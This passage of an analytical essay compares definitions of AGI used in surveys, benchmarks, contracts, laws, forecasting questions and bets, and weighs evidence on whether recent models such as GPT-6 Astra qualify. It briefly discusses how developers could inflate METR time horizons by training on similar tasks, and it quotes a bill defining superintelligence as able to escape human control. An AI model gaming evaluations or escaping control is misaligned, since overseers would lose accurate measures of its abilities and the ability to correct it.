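The charter doesn't mention cost either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, compares how much an AI and a person have to spend to achieve the same improvement. The budget at which they are equally good value is the "expenditure horizon". METR tried this on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and found horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six AI models. Each model was better value than a person only on budgets below its horizon.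 METR warns that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, but the result shows how an AI can outperform people on a job when the budget is small and do worse than them when it is large.

### Definitions written for forecasters

People who survey experts need more exact wording, because the respondents' forecasts have to concern the same event. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, asked about "high-level machine intelligence" that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". (Their questionnaire appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025).)

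The research group AI Impacts kept the name but raised the standard. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, count high-level machine intelligence as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". "Most professions" has become "every task", and the machine now has to be cheaper as well as better. It is easy to confuse the two versions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to the forecasts that Grace and colleagues collected. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of that report, which the think tank RAND published.)

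Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the researchers surveyed gave machines a 50 per cent chance of mastering all tasks by 2047 but all occupations only by 2116, although the two events sound almost identical, since occupations consist of tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates as 2042 and 2098 in the latest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

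Grace and colleagues told respondents to disregard adoption in the question about full automation too, so Sarma and colleagues misread the question when they explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point out that respondents first had to consider particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further off. The format of the question also affected the answers. People given a probability and asked for the year put a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those given a year and asked for the probability put it 34 years away.

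In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, gave its panel of experts a definition that settles most of what the charter leaves open. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, as professionals performed in 2025, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
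- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Fixing the human baseline at 2025 keeps it from rising as people adopt AI. But the word "every" makes the standard very demanding, because a system fails if it can do only 85 per cent of the tasks in one obscure office job. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050.

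### Growth in output

Another approach is based on AI's effect on total output rather than on tasks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports on a forecasting tournament whose organisers defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world output in one year, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 115 per cent of the highest output in any earlier year. The comparison with the highest earlier year excludes recoveries from a slump. For example, if output fell from 100 to 80 and then rose to 95, it would have grown by almost 19 per cent in a year but would still be below its old peak.

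Anyone with the official statistics can apply this definition, but it doesn't mention AI. A boom with some other cause would satisfy it, so a checker would still have to show that AI was responsible. The organisers also asked about AGI, which they defined as a scenario in which cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour or brings about a comparable transformation. The tournament's superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) gave a 13 per cent chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.8 per cent chance of the growth in output.

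### Tests on real work

No test covers all economically valuable work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest in range of occupations. It uses more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and over 60,000 ratings of AI output by experienced workers. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent of the time by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97 per cent on most text-based tasks by 2030 if the trend continues.

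The study includes only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so it doesn't show that AI could already do "most" work in 2024. The projection for 2030 concerns work of "minimally sufficient quality", whereas the charter requires AI to outperform people. A high success rate on separate tasks can also mean a much lower success rate on a whole job. If a job needs ten tasks done correctly in a row, and a system gets each one right 90 per cent of the time independently of the others, it completes the job only 35 per cent of the time.

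Whether AI matches human professionals depends heavily on the unit of work, as two tests from 2025 show. For GDPval, OpenAI asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's product with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI gave AI agents 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

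These results are old, and current models would surely do better on both. Part of the difference in 2025 came from the kinds of work included. GDPval also gives the system a well-defined task with the necessary documents, while a freelance project may need many files in several formats that must fit together, and one bad file can lead the client to reject the whole project.

### METR's time horizon

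The most widely cited measure of AI's ability to do work is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and keeps a running record in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The estimate takes three steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates.
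2. It gives the same tasks to a model in a suitable harness, usually six times each.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the 50 per cent time horizon.

The time horizon thus describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

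*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists software task lengths of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The early figures make it harder to date AGI to 2022 or 2023 on economic grounds, because the models of those years could reliably do only very short pieces of software work, and software is one of the fields in which AI has advanced furthest.

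The later figures are much less certain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To place the curve, METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, but the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. When a model succeeds at many of those, METR has few failures left for locating where the curve falls, and one or two different results would move the estimate by hours. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026, is at about that limit. The timings are also noisy. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one suggested correction lowers the horizons of leading models by about 30 per cent, though METR cannot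 rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar for work that somebody has to depend on. The horizon is much shorter at a higher bar. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 per cent success. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

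The horizon also varies widely by type of work. In a note on the horizon's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The same note mentions a set of paid freelance software jobs on which a job's price did not predict whether a model succeeded. This makes it harder to convert hours into economic value.

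METR's tasks are also tidier than a real job. Each is self-contained, with instructions and a result that a computer can score, and the human baseline is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that mistakes are rarely penalized in these tasks and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI and finds that it handles much shorter tasks there than the charts suggest. METR agrees with much of this and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. These objections weaken the trend, which has continued for years, less than they weaken any particular value, but a pass mark for AGI would have to be a particular value.

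### A system that does 80 per cent of every job

A hypothetical system can do 80 per cent of the tasks in every occupation, including the physical ones, without help. It does them better than the best professionals and at a hundredth of the cost. It can't do the remaining 20 per cent, and every job includes some of those tasks, so employers keep all their staff. In this example, all tasks take equal time and earn equal pay, so the share is 80 per cent whether one counts tasks, hours or pay.

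| Definition | Is the system AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, counting tasks | Yes | 80 per cent is "most" |
| OpenAI's charter, counting whole jobs | No | It cannot do a single job alone |
| Müller and Bostrom | No | It cannot carry out a profession |
| Grace and colleagues, either question | No | Every job has tasks it cannot do |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | The pass mark is 90 per cent |
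| Full substitute for labour | No | Every job still needs a person |
| Output above 115 per cent of the earlier peak | Depends | The speed of adoption decides |

In the last row, if workers hand over 80 per cent of their tasks and spend all their time on the other 20 per cent, each can produce up to five times as much, provided there are enough materials and customers. A fivefold increase spread evenly over 11 years is growth of nearly 16 per cent a year, which is enough to meet the definition. Spread over 20 years, it is about 8 per cent a year, which falls short even with the world's usual growth of around 3 per cent added. So whether the same system counts as transformative would depend on how quickly the world adopted it, and it would not have replaced anybody in either case.

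### Capability and adoption

Sarma and colleagues separate three dates: when a system with a given capability first exists, when people use it widely in products and workplaces, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

AI can meet a definition based on the work it can do long before it meets one based on economic effect. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. AI could spread faster because it needs no new wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might speed up its own adoption. But trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one. *AI can do the work. Companies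 still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that METR's results for Mythos will not by themselves persuade American companies to hand work over to AI.

This gap affects the number of years in "AGI has existed for N years without catastrophe". Suppose a laboratory finishes a system in 2027 that could do all office work, and the effect on world output appears in 2045. AGI began in 2027 under a definition based on feasibility, but in 2045 under the growth definition, so a disaster the system caused in 2035 would have happened before AGI existed under the growth definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition would probably give a date in between, because it requires a system to be on sale, which excludes any model a laboratory keeps for itself, however capable. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities can matter before a system is in wide use, so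 the later dates leave out years that ought to count when checking a safety record.

### Gaming, prices and law

Supporters of these definitions can say that economic results are hard to fake. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble a benchmark, but it can't fake a 15 per cent rise in world output, and a client who gets a useless report won't pay for another. Wages and output are also what many people have in mind when they worry about AGI. But tests that stand in for economic results are not automatically as hard to fake. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. Because the topics were public, a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, even unintentionally.

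The main objection is that under an economic definition, a system can gain or lose AGI status without changing. Under the rule that running an AGI may cost at most five times as much as human labour, a system that costs $200 an hour qualifies where the equivalent worker costs $50 an hour, but not where the worker costs $10. If a higher electricity bill raises the system's cost to $300, it no longer qualifies even where the worker costs $50. The profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on depends even more on business conditions.

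Law and habit can also keep a capable system from meeting a definition that requires adoption. If the law requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis, hospitals will keep employing doctors even if a program diagnoses better, and some patients would insist on a doctor even without such a law. Grace and colleagues' instruction to think of feasibility removes this problem, but a checker can then no longer rely on public evidence about employment and output. Somebody has to test the system to find out what it could do if people let it.

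## Definitions used in contracts, laws, forecasts and bets

When a contract, law, forecasting question or bet depends on whether a system is AGI, the people who draft it have to choose who will judge that and what evidence the judge will use. A ruling would provide a date from which to count the years of AGI.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing. The term "pre-AGI" excluded AGI from the deal. OpenAI's nonprofit parent had promised that AGI would benefit everyone, which would have been a hard promise to keep if one investor held the rights to AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the AGI clause from this 2019 announcement through its later versions.

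The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI in almost the same way as OpenAI's charter. The only difference is that the contract refers to "a highly autonomous system", in the singular, which makes it harder for a collection of narrow programs to qualify.

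VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* reported that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system. OpenAI was therefore both a party to the agreement and the judge of whether AGI had been attained. Its board had to rely on the charter's wording, which leaves unclear which humans and which work count, and how much supervision is allowed.

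According to a December 2024 report by the news site The Information on documents that OpenAI had given to investors, a later, undisclosed agreement from 2023 set a financial threshold for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This figure comes from the investors' entitlement, not from any theory of intelligence. The threshold was presumably meant to ensure that Microsoft would not lose its rights before OpenAI could pay what it owed.

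The profit threshold is also inexact. An accountant can determine whether a company has earned $100 billion, but a system's *ability* to earn it is a prediction. A system that makes $5 billion in profit a year will reach $100 billion in 20 years if customers stay and no rival undercuts its price. Whether it has the ability today depends on the number of years allowed and the assumptions made about competitors. A very profitable narrow product, such as a program that places advertisements, might also meet the threshold.

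In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Under the published terms, the panel would not examine a system until OpenAI declared it to be AGI. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* noted that the companies had not released details of how they would pick the panel. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the definition the panel would apply was also unclear.

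A verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which Transformer puts at roughly 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. Yet both companies' chief executives had been dismissive of the term. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* recalls that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" only two months before the new deal. He and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were by then aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would "define what that means" when the time came. A developer that waits until it has built the system can easily write a definition that the system meets.

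The clause lasted another six months. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement whose published summary does not mention AGI. Microsoft posted the same terms in the same words.

| Term of the deal | October 2025 | April 2026 |
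|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

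The payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this phrase to mean that the clause has ended, as do Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. They are almost certainly right about the payments and the exclusivity. But the companies never explicitly said that they had abolished the clause or dismissed the panel, and they did not say what happened to the research methods, so part of the AGI condition could still apply to those methods.

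OpenAI did not formally declare AGI while the clause was in force, although doing so would have saved it money. It may have had no system it believed would qualify, or it may equally have wanted to avoid a fight with a company that supplied much of its computing power. The lack of a declaration is therefore weak evidence against an arrival date before 2026. Greg Brockman's claim in September 2026 that AGI had arrived is also only weak evidence that it had, because he made it five months after the amendment, when no panel would examine it and no payment depended on it.

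### Laws that count computation

Legislators have mostly avoided the word AGI. They need a rule that companies can use to determine in advance whether they have to comply, and a board's opinion or a panel's verdict would come too late.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This seems close to Sloan's literal reading of "general". To make the definition workable, the European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 with a rough test. A model is general-purpose if developers used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication) to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exempt a model that passes the threshold but can do only a narrow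 job, such as transcribing speech.

The Act puts heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class for models about as capable as the most advanced ones. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer calculates this figure and must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the class, based on evidence such as its test results and number of users.

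Anyone can estimate where an early language model falls, using a standard approximation:

> training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about three times the Commission's lower threshold and a thirtieth of the higher one. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the higher threshold. Someone who mistook the European categories for a definition of AGI would date its arrival to 2020 using the lower threshold and 2023 using the higher one, which are two of the dates that enthusiasts give.

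The Act has no human baseline, so a model can be general-purpose in law while doing every one of its tasks worse than a schoolchild. Sloan could fairly cite the Act to support his view that GPT-3 was general, but the Act does not help show that GPT-3 had reached human level.

American states set the threshold higher. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", which are trained on broad data, for general use, with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Developers have extra duties if they and their affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different financial test, based on whether the computing for a model had cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the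 act close to California's, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

Training computation is a practical measure for a regulator because a developer knows how much it plans to use before training begins, and an inspector could check that figure against chip purchases and electricity bills. But it doesn't directly measure what a model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in 2026 may be more capable than one that exceeded that threshold in 2023. The count also leaves out most of the computing a model does when it works on a problem for hours after its release. A revenue threshold places heavier duties on a rich company than on a small one for the same model, which is a sensible way to divide paperwork but doesn't help decide whether the model is AGI.

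Some American texts use the term AGI. For example, the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI. The committee's job is to plan, so nobody gains or loses anything when a system qualifies as AGI.

A Senate bill goes further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" by three features:

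- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals.
- It can match or exceed human performance in most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The second feature is a much lower standard than Good's for a superintelligence, and closer to what most authors mean by AGI. The third makes the danger part of the definition. If a system really had all three features for five years and did no harm, its record would be direct evidence about the warnings. But a sceptic could always reply that the system must have been unable to escape control, and so never qualified. A definition that leaves out the danger avoids this argument.

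### Two forecasting questions about AGI

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. Its staff settle each question using written resolution criteria. Two questions are about when somebody will have devised, tested and publicly announced an AGI, one for a "weakly general" system and one for the "first general" system.

A weakly general system must do four things:

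1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges held typed conversations with people and programs.
2. Score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to know what "it" is.
3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
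4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

The criteria for the first general system are harder:

1. Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
2. Assemble a detailed model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari or something equivalent, from written instructions, given a suitable robot body.
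3. Average at least 90 per cent on a large multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with at least 75 per cent in every subject.
4. Solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Both questions require the system to be "unified". Metaculus explains that the system should be able, for instance, to describe its reasoning on an exam problem or report on its progress in the game. The purpose is to exclude a set of separate programs with a switch that selects which one to run.

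Critics complain that a system could meet these criteria without being general. A developer could train an existing language model further on exam problems, Winograd sentences and the Atari game. The result would count as unified because it would be a single network that could talk about what it was doing. It might still be poor at everything else, and the extra training could even have made it worse. The questions' defenders answer that one system would find four such different tasks hard unless it had broad ability, and that no developer seems to have bothered to build a specialist of this kind. The second point only describes what developers have wanted to do so far, and a company that wanted the publicity could build one.

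The Turing test is therefore the main test of generality, since a judge can ask about anything. Its difficulty depends on whether the judges know the typical mistakes of language models and whether the human participants try to seem human. The first-general question deals with this by requiring hostile judges and letting Metaculus staff, rather than the written rule, decide whether the test was well designed.

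The weaker question also has the opposite fault, because a system could have the ability and still not count. The Loebner contest, for example, last took place in 2019. The exam condition is a bigger problem, because a model that has read much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and its developer is unlikely to publish a list. The question could therefore stay open on Metaculus even if a system has all four abilities, simply because nobody has staged the right demonstration.

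In late October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the first general system. The forecasters' middle 50% range for the weaker system began on 23 September 2026, so they gave about a one-in-four chance that the date had already passed, although nobody had yet settled the question. Some of that probability may come from people who had not revised old forecasts, but it also fits a question whose answer depends on paperwork.

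In a third question, Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligence, and the median answer was 28. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general system. This order looks strange, but it doesn't prove that the forecasters are confused, since different people answered the three questions and medians can't strictly be added. The forecasts could even be coherent, if forecasters think that mastering mental work will take less time than getting a robot to build the Ferrari.

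None of the eight tasks is dangerous in itself. Much of the fear of AGI comes from Good's argument that machines could design better machines, and neither question tests for that ability. A question about when an AI will match the researchers at the leading companies would be closer to the warnings, but its criteria would need as much care. For example, Metaculus has a question about an AI that can build a programming system that can in turn build a speech recogniser "from scratch". Some readers argue that current models already qualify because they can copy standard designs and download the data, while others take "from scratch" to mean inventing a new design. To settle a stricter version, somebody would have to build the system that people are worried about.

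### "Five Years After AGI"

The closest thing to a formal version of "AGI has existed for N years without catastrophe" is *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a set of 33 Metaculus questions about the world when N is 5. Forecasters are to assume that AGI has not caused human extinction unless a question indicates otherwise. Will Aldred, who worked at Metaculus when the series began in July 2024, explained this assumption in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*. He put the chance of doom at around 60 per cent, but thought it was worth planning for the world after AGI in case humanity survives.

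*Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) drops the assumption and asks for the probability that nobody will be left. In October 2025 the forecast was 2 per cent, from 142 forecasters. A year later it was 1 per cent, from 168. Although the forecast halved, it fell by only one percentage point, and the membership of the small group of volunteers had changed.

The five-year period starts when AGI arrives, presumably by the standard of the "first general" question, since Metaculus labels the other one weak. By that standard the period has not begun, whereas by Sloan's more than six years have passed. If the first general system arrives on the median forecast date in November 2030, the five years will end in November 2035, less than two months before the question's scheduled resolution on 1 January 2036. The forecasters put the chance that it arrives too late for the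 five years to end by then at nearly half.

If the question resolves "no", that will establish a precise but narrow version of the claim, because it will rule out only extinction. A disaster that killed half of humanity would still give "no" as the answer. The forecasters do not expect anything like that. Their median forecast for the human population five years after AGI is 8.79 billion, with a middle range from 8.4 to 9.28 billion. They expect the world economy to be growing by 7.4 per cent a year, about half the rate in the growth definition of transformative AI, although only 35 people answered that question.

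The low figure for extinction needs caution for another reason, which is that nobody can collect on a correct forecast of it. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is p and reports q. If somebody were around to award points in either case, the expected score would be:

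> p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

This is highest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But if humans are extinct, there is no one to award or receive the points, and the first term disappears. The remaining term, (1 − p) × ln(1 − q), is highest when q is 0, whatever the forecaster believes. If humans survive, someone who shares Aldred's 60 per cent and reports it will score ln(0.4), or −0.92. The same person would score −0.01 by reporting 1 per cent.

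This means that the scoring gives forecasters no reason to be honest, and that only those who said "no" can ever have a good track record on this question. The usual argument for trusting forecasting sites, that bad forecasters lose points and good ones gain them, therefore fails here. This does not prove that forecasters are answering dishonestly, since few people care much about points they might receive in 2036, and many probably write down what they think.

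### Bets

A bet on the end of the world has the same problem, but paying the pessimist in advance partly solves it. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers of the warnings. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If AI does end the world by then, Yudkowsky will already have had the use of the $100.

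Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet combines a seemingly even bet with a loan. Repaying double after 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. Someone who would otherwise have borrowed on a credit card could gain from these terms without expecting a catastrophe, so readers cannot infer the bettor's probability of doom from the odds. The bet does have a clear, checkable deadline, and because its terms don't mention AGI, the two need not argue about when the period began.

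Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed a bet on AI capability at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if a panel of judges determines that AI systems can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If AI can do fewer than eight, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage breaks even on average only if his chance of winning is 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91 per cent.

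| Task | What the judges have to settle |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Whether the system has seen reviews; how many errors it may make |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what the text only implies | The same |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | What is engaging |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Which games; which harness |
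| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | How persuasive; how many briefs |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or with a non-expert user | How to show that no bugs remain |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help | Literary merit |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help | Literary merit |
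| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help | Importance; how much people contributed |
| Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | How many proofs; how much guidance |

The list is stricter than "eight out of ten" suggests. Three of the tasks require work of prize-winning quality, so even if AI can do the other seven, Brundage needs at least one of those three. Prize juries often take years to recognise a book, and especially a discovery, so the panel will have to guess how the juries would judge the work.

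With about a year left, the public evidence is strongest for mathematics, code and games. In 2025 Math Inc. used its system Gauss, with some guidance from experts, to turn a proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem into computer-checkable code, but the bet requires this for "arbitrary proofs". The long software tasks in METR's recent measurements are relevant to the coding task, though METR's usual pass mark is 50 per cent, far short of the bet's "reliably". Zvi's complaint that the newest Astra often misreads what its user wanted also counts against success here, because the bet allows for a customer who cannot program. For games, the nearest evidence is ARC-AGI-3, but GPT-6 Astra's score depends so much on the harness that the judges might have to choose one before ruling.

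Courts keep catching lawyers who file briefs with invented cases. This shows that careless people use chatbots badly, but it is misleading evidence for the legal task because it doesn't show how well the best system would do if it checked every citation against a database. For the film and the novel, the judges will need works that came out after the system's training ended, or they will be testing its memory of reviews. The biographies need a fact-checker. The judges will have to argue about taste when they assess the books and screenplays, because no measurement can settle it.

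Even a win for Brundage would not show that AGI exists by most of the definitions above. The bet's terms refer to "AI systems", so one program may watch the film while another writes the proof, whereas Metaculus requires a single unified system. A win also would not establish a start date, because the judges rule on what AI can do by the end of 2027, and the eighth task might have become possible any day before then.

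## Testing whether a particular system qualifies

The argument's first premise is that a particular system met a stated capability standard at a particular time. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, is the best-documented candidate. Within days, OpenAI's president and the head of one of its chip suppliers both said that AGI had arrived, and outside testers had already evaluated the model. There is far less evidence for the same claim about a system from 2020 or 2022.

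### What Brockman and Huang said

At Astra's launch briefing, Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to eventually date the creation of AGI to about this time, possibly to this model. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that, when pressed by reporters, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left others to decide whether Astra qualified, though he personally thought it did. He was vaguer still before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI's launch page does not call Astra AGI, and Sam Altman had recently dismissed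 the term as irrelevant marketing.

Jensen Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. The technology news site TNW (2026) notes that he also mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used in Astra's training, and that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. His earlier statements are a bigger problem for anyone citing him as evidence than his commercial interest, which does not make the claim false. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, published when the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, reported that he had recently said AGI was already here. If he used the same standard both times, Astra did not bring about AGI, and its ARC-AGI-3 score cannot be the reason for his view.

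Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Brockman did not name a definition or a test either, so anyone checking whether Astra qualifies has to choose the standard, and the verdict will partly depend on that choice.

### Games without instructions

Brockman emphasized Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to try things, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

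The score depends on efficiency as well as success. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. If that median is 40, a system that finds the solution only after 400 actions gets little credit. With the more favourable of two harnesses, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

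That result surprised the test's designers, who had expected machines to need much more trial and error than people even after machines could finish the games. François Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, requires this kind of evidence. But the number of actions covers only what happens inside the game and leaves out what the model absorbed in training, which could include many similar puzzles.

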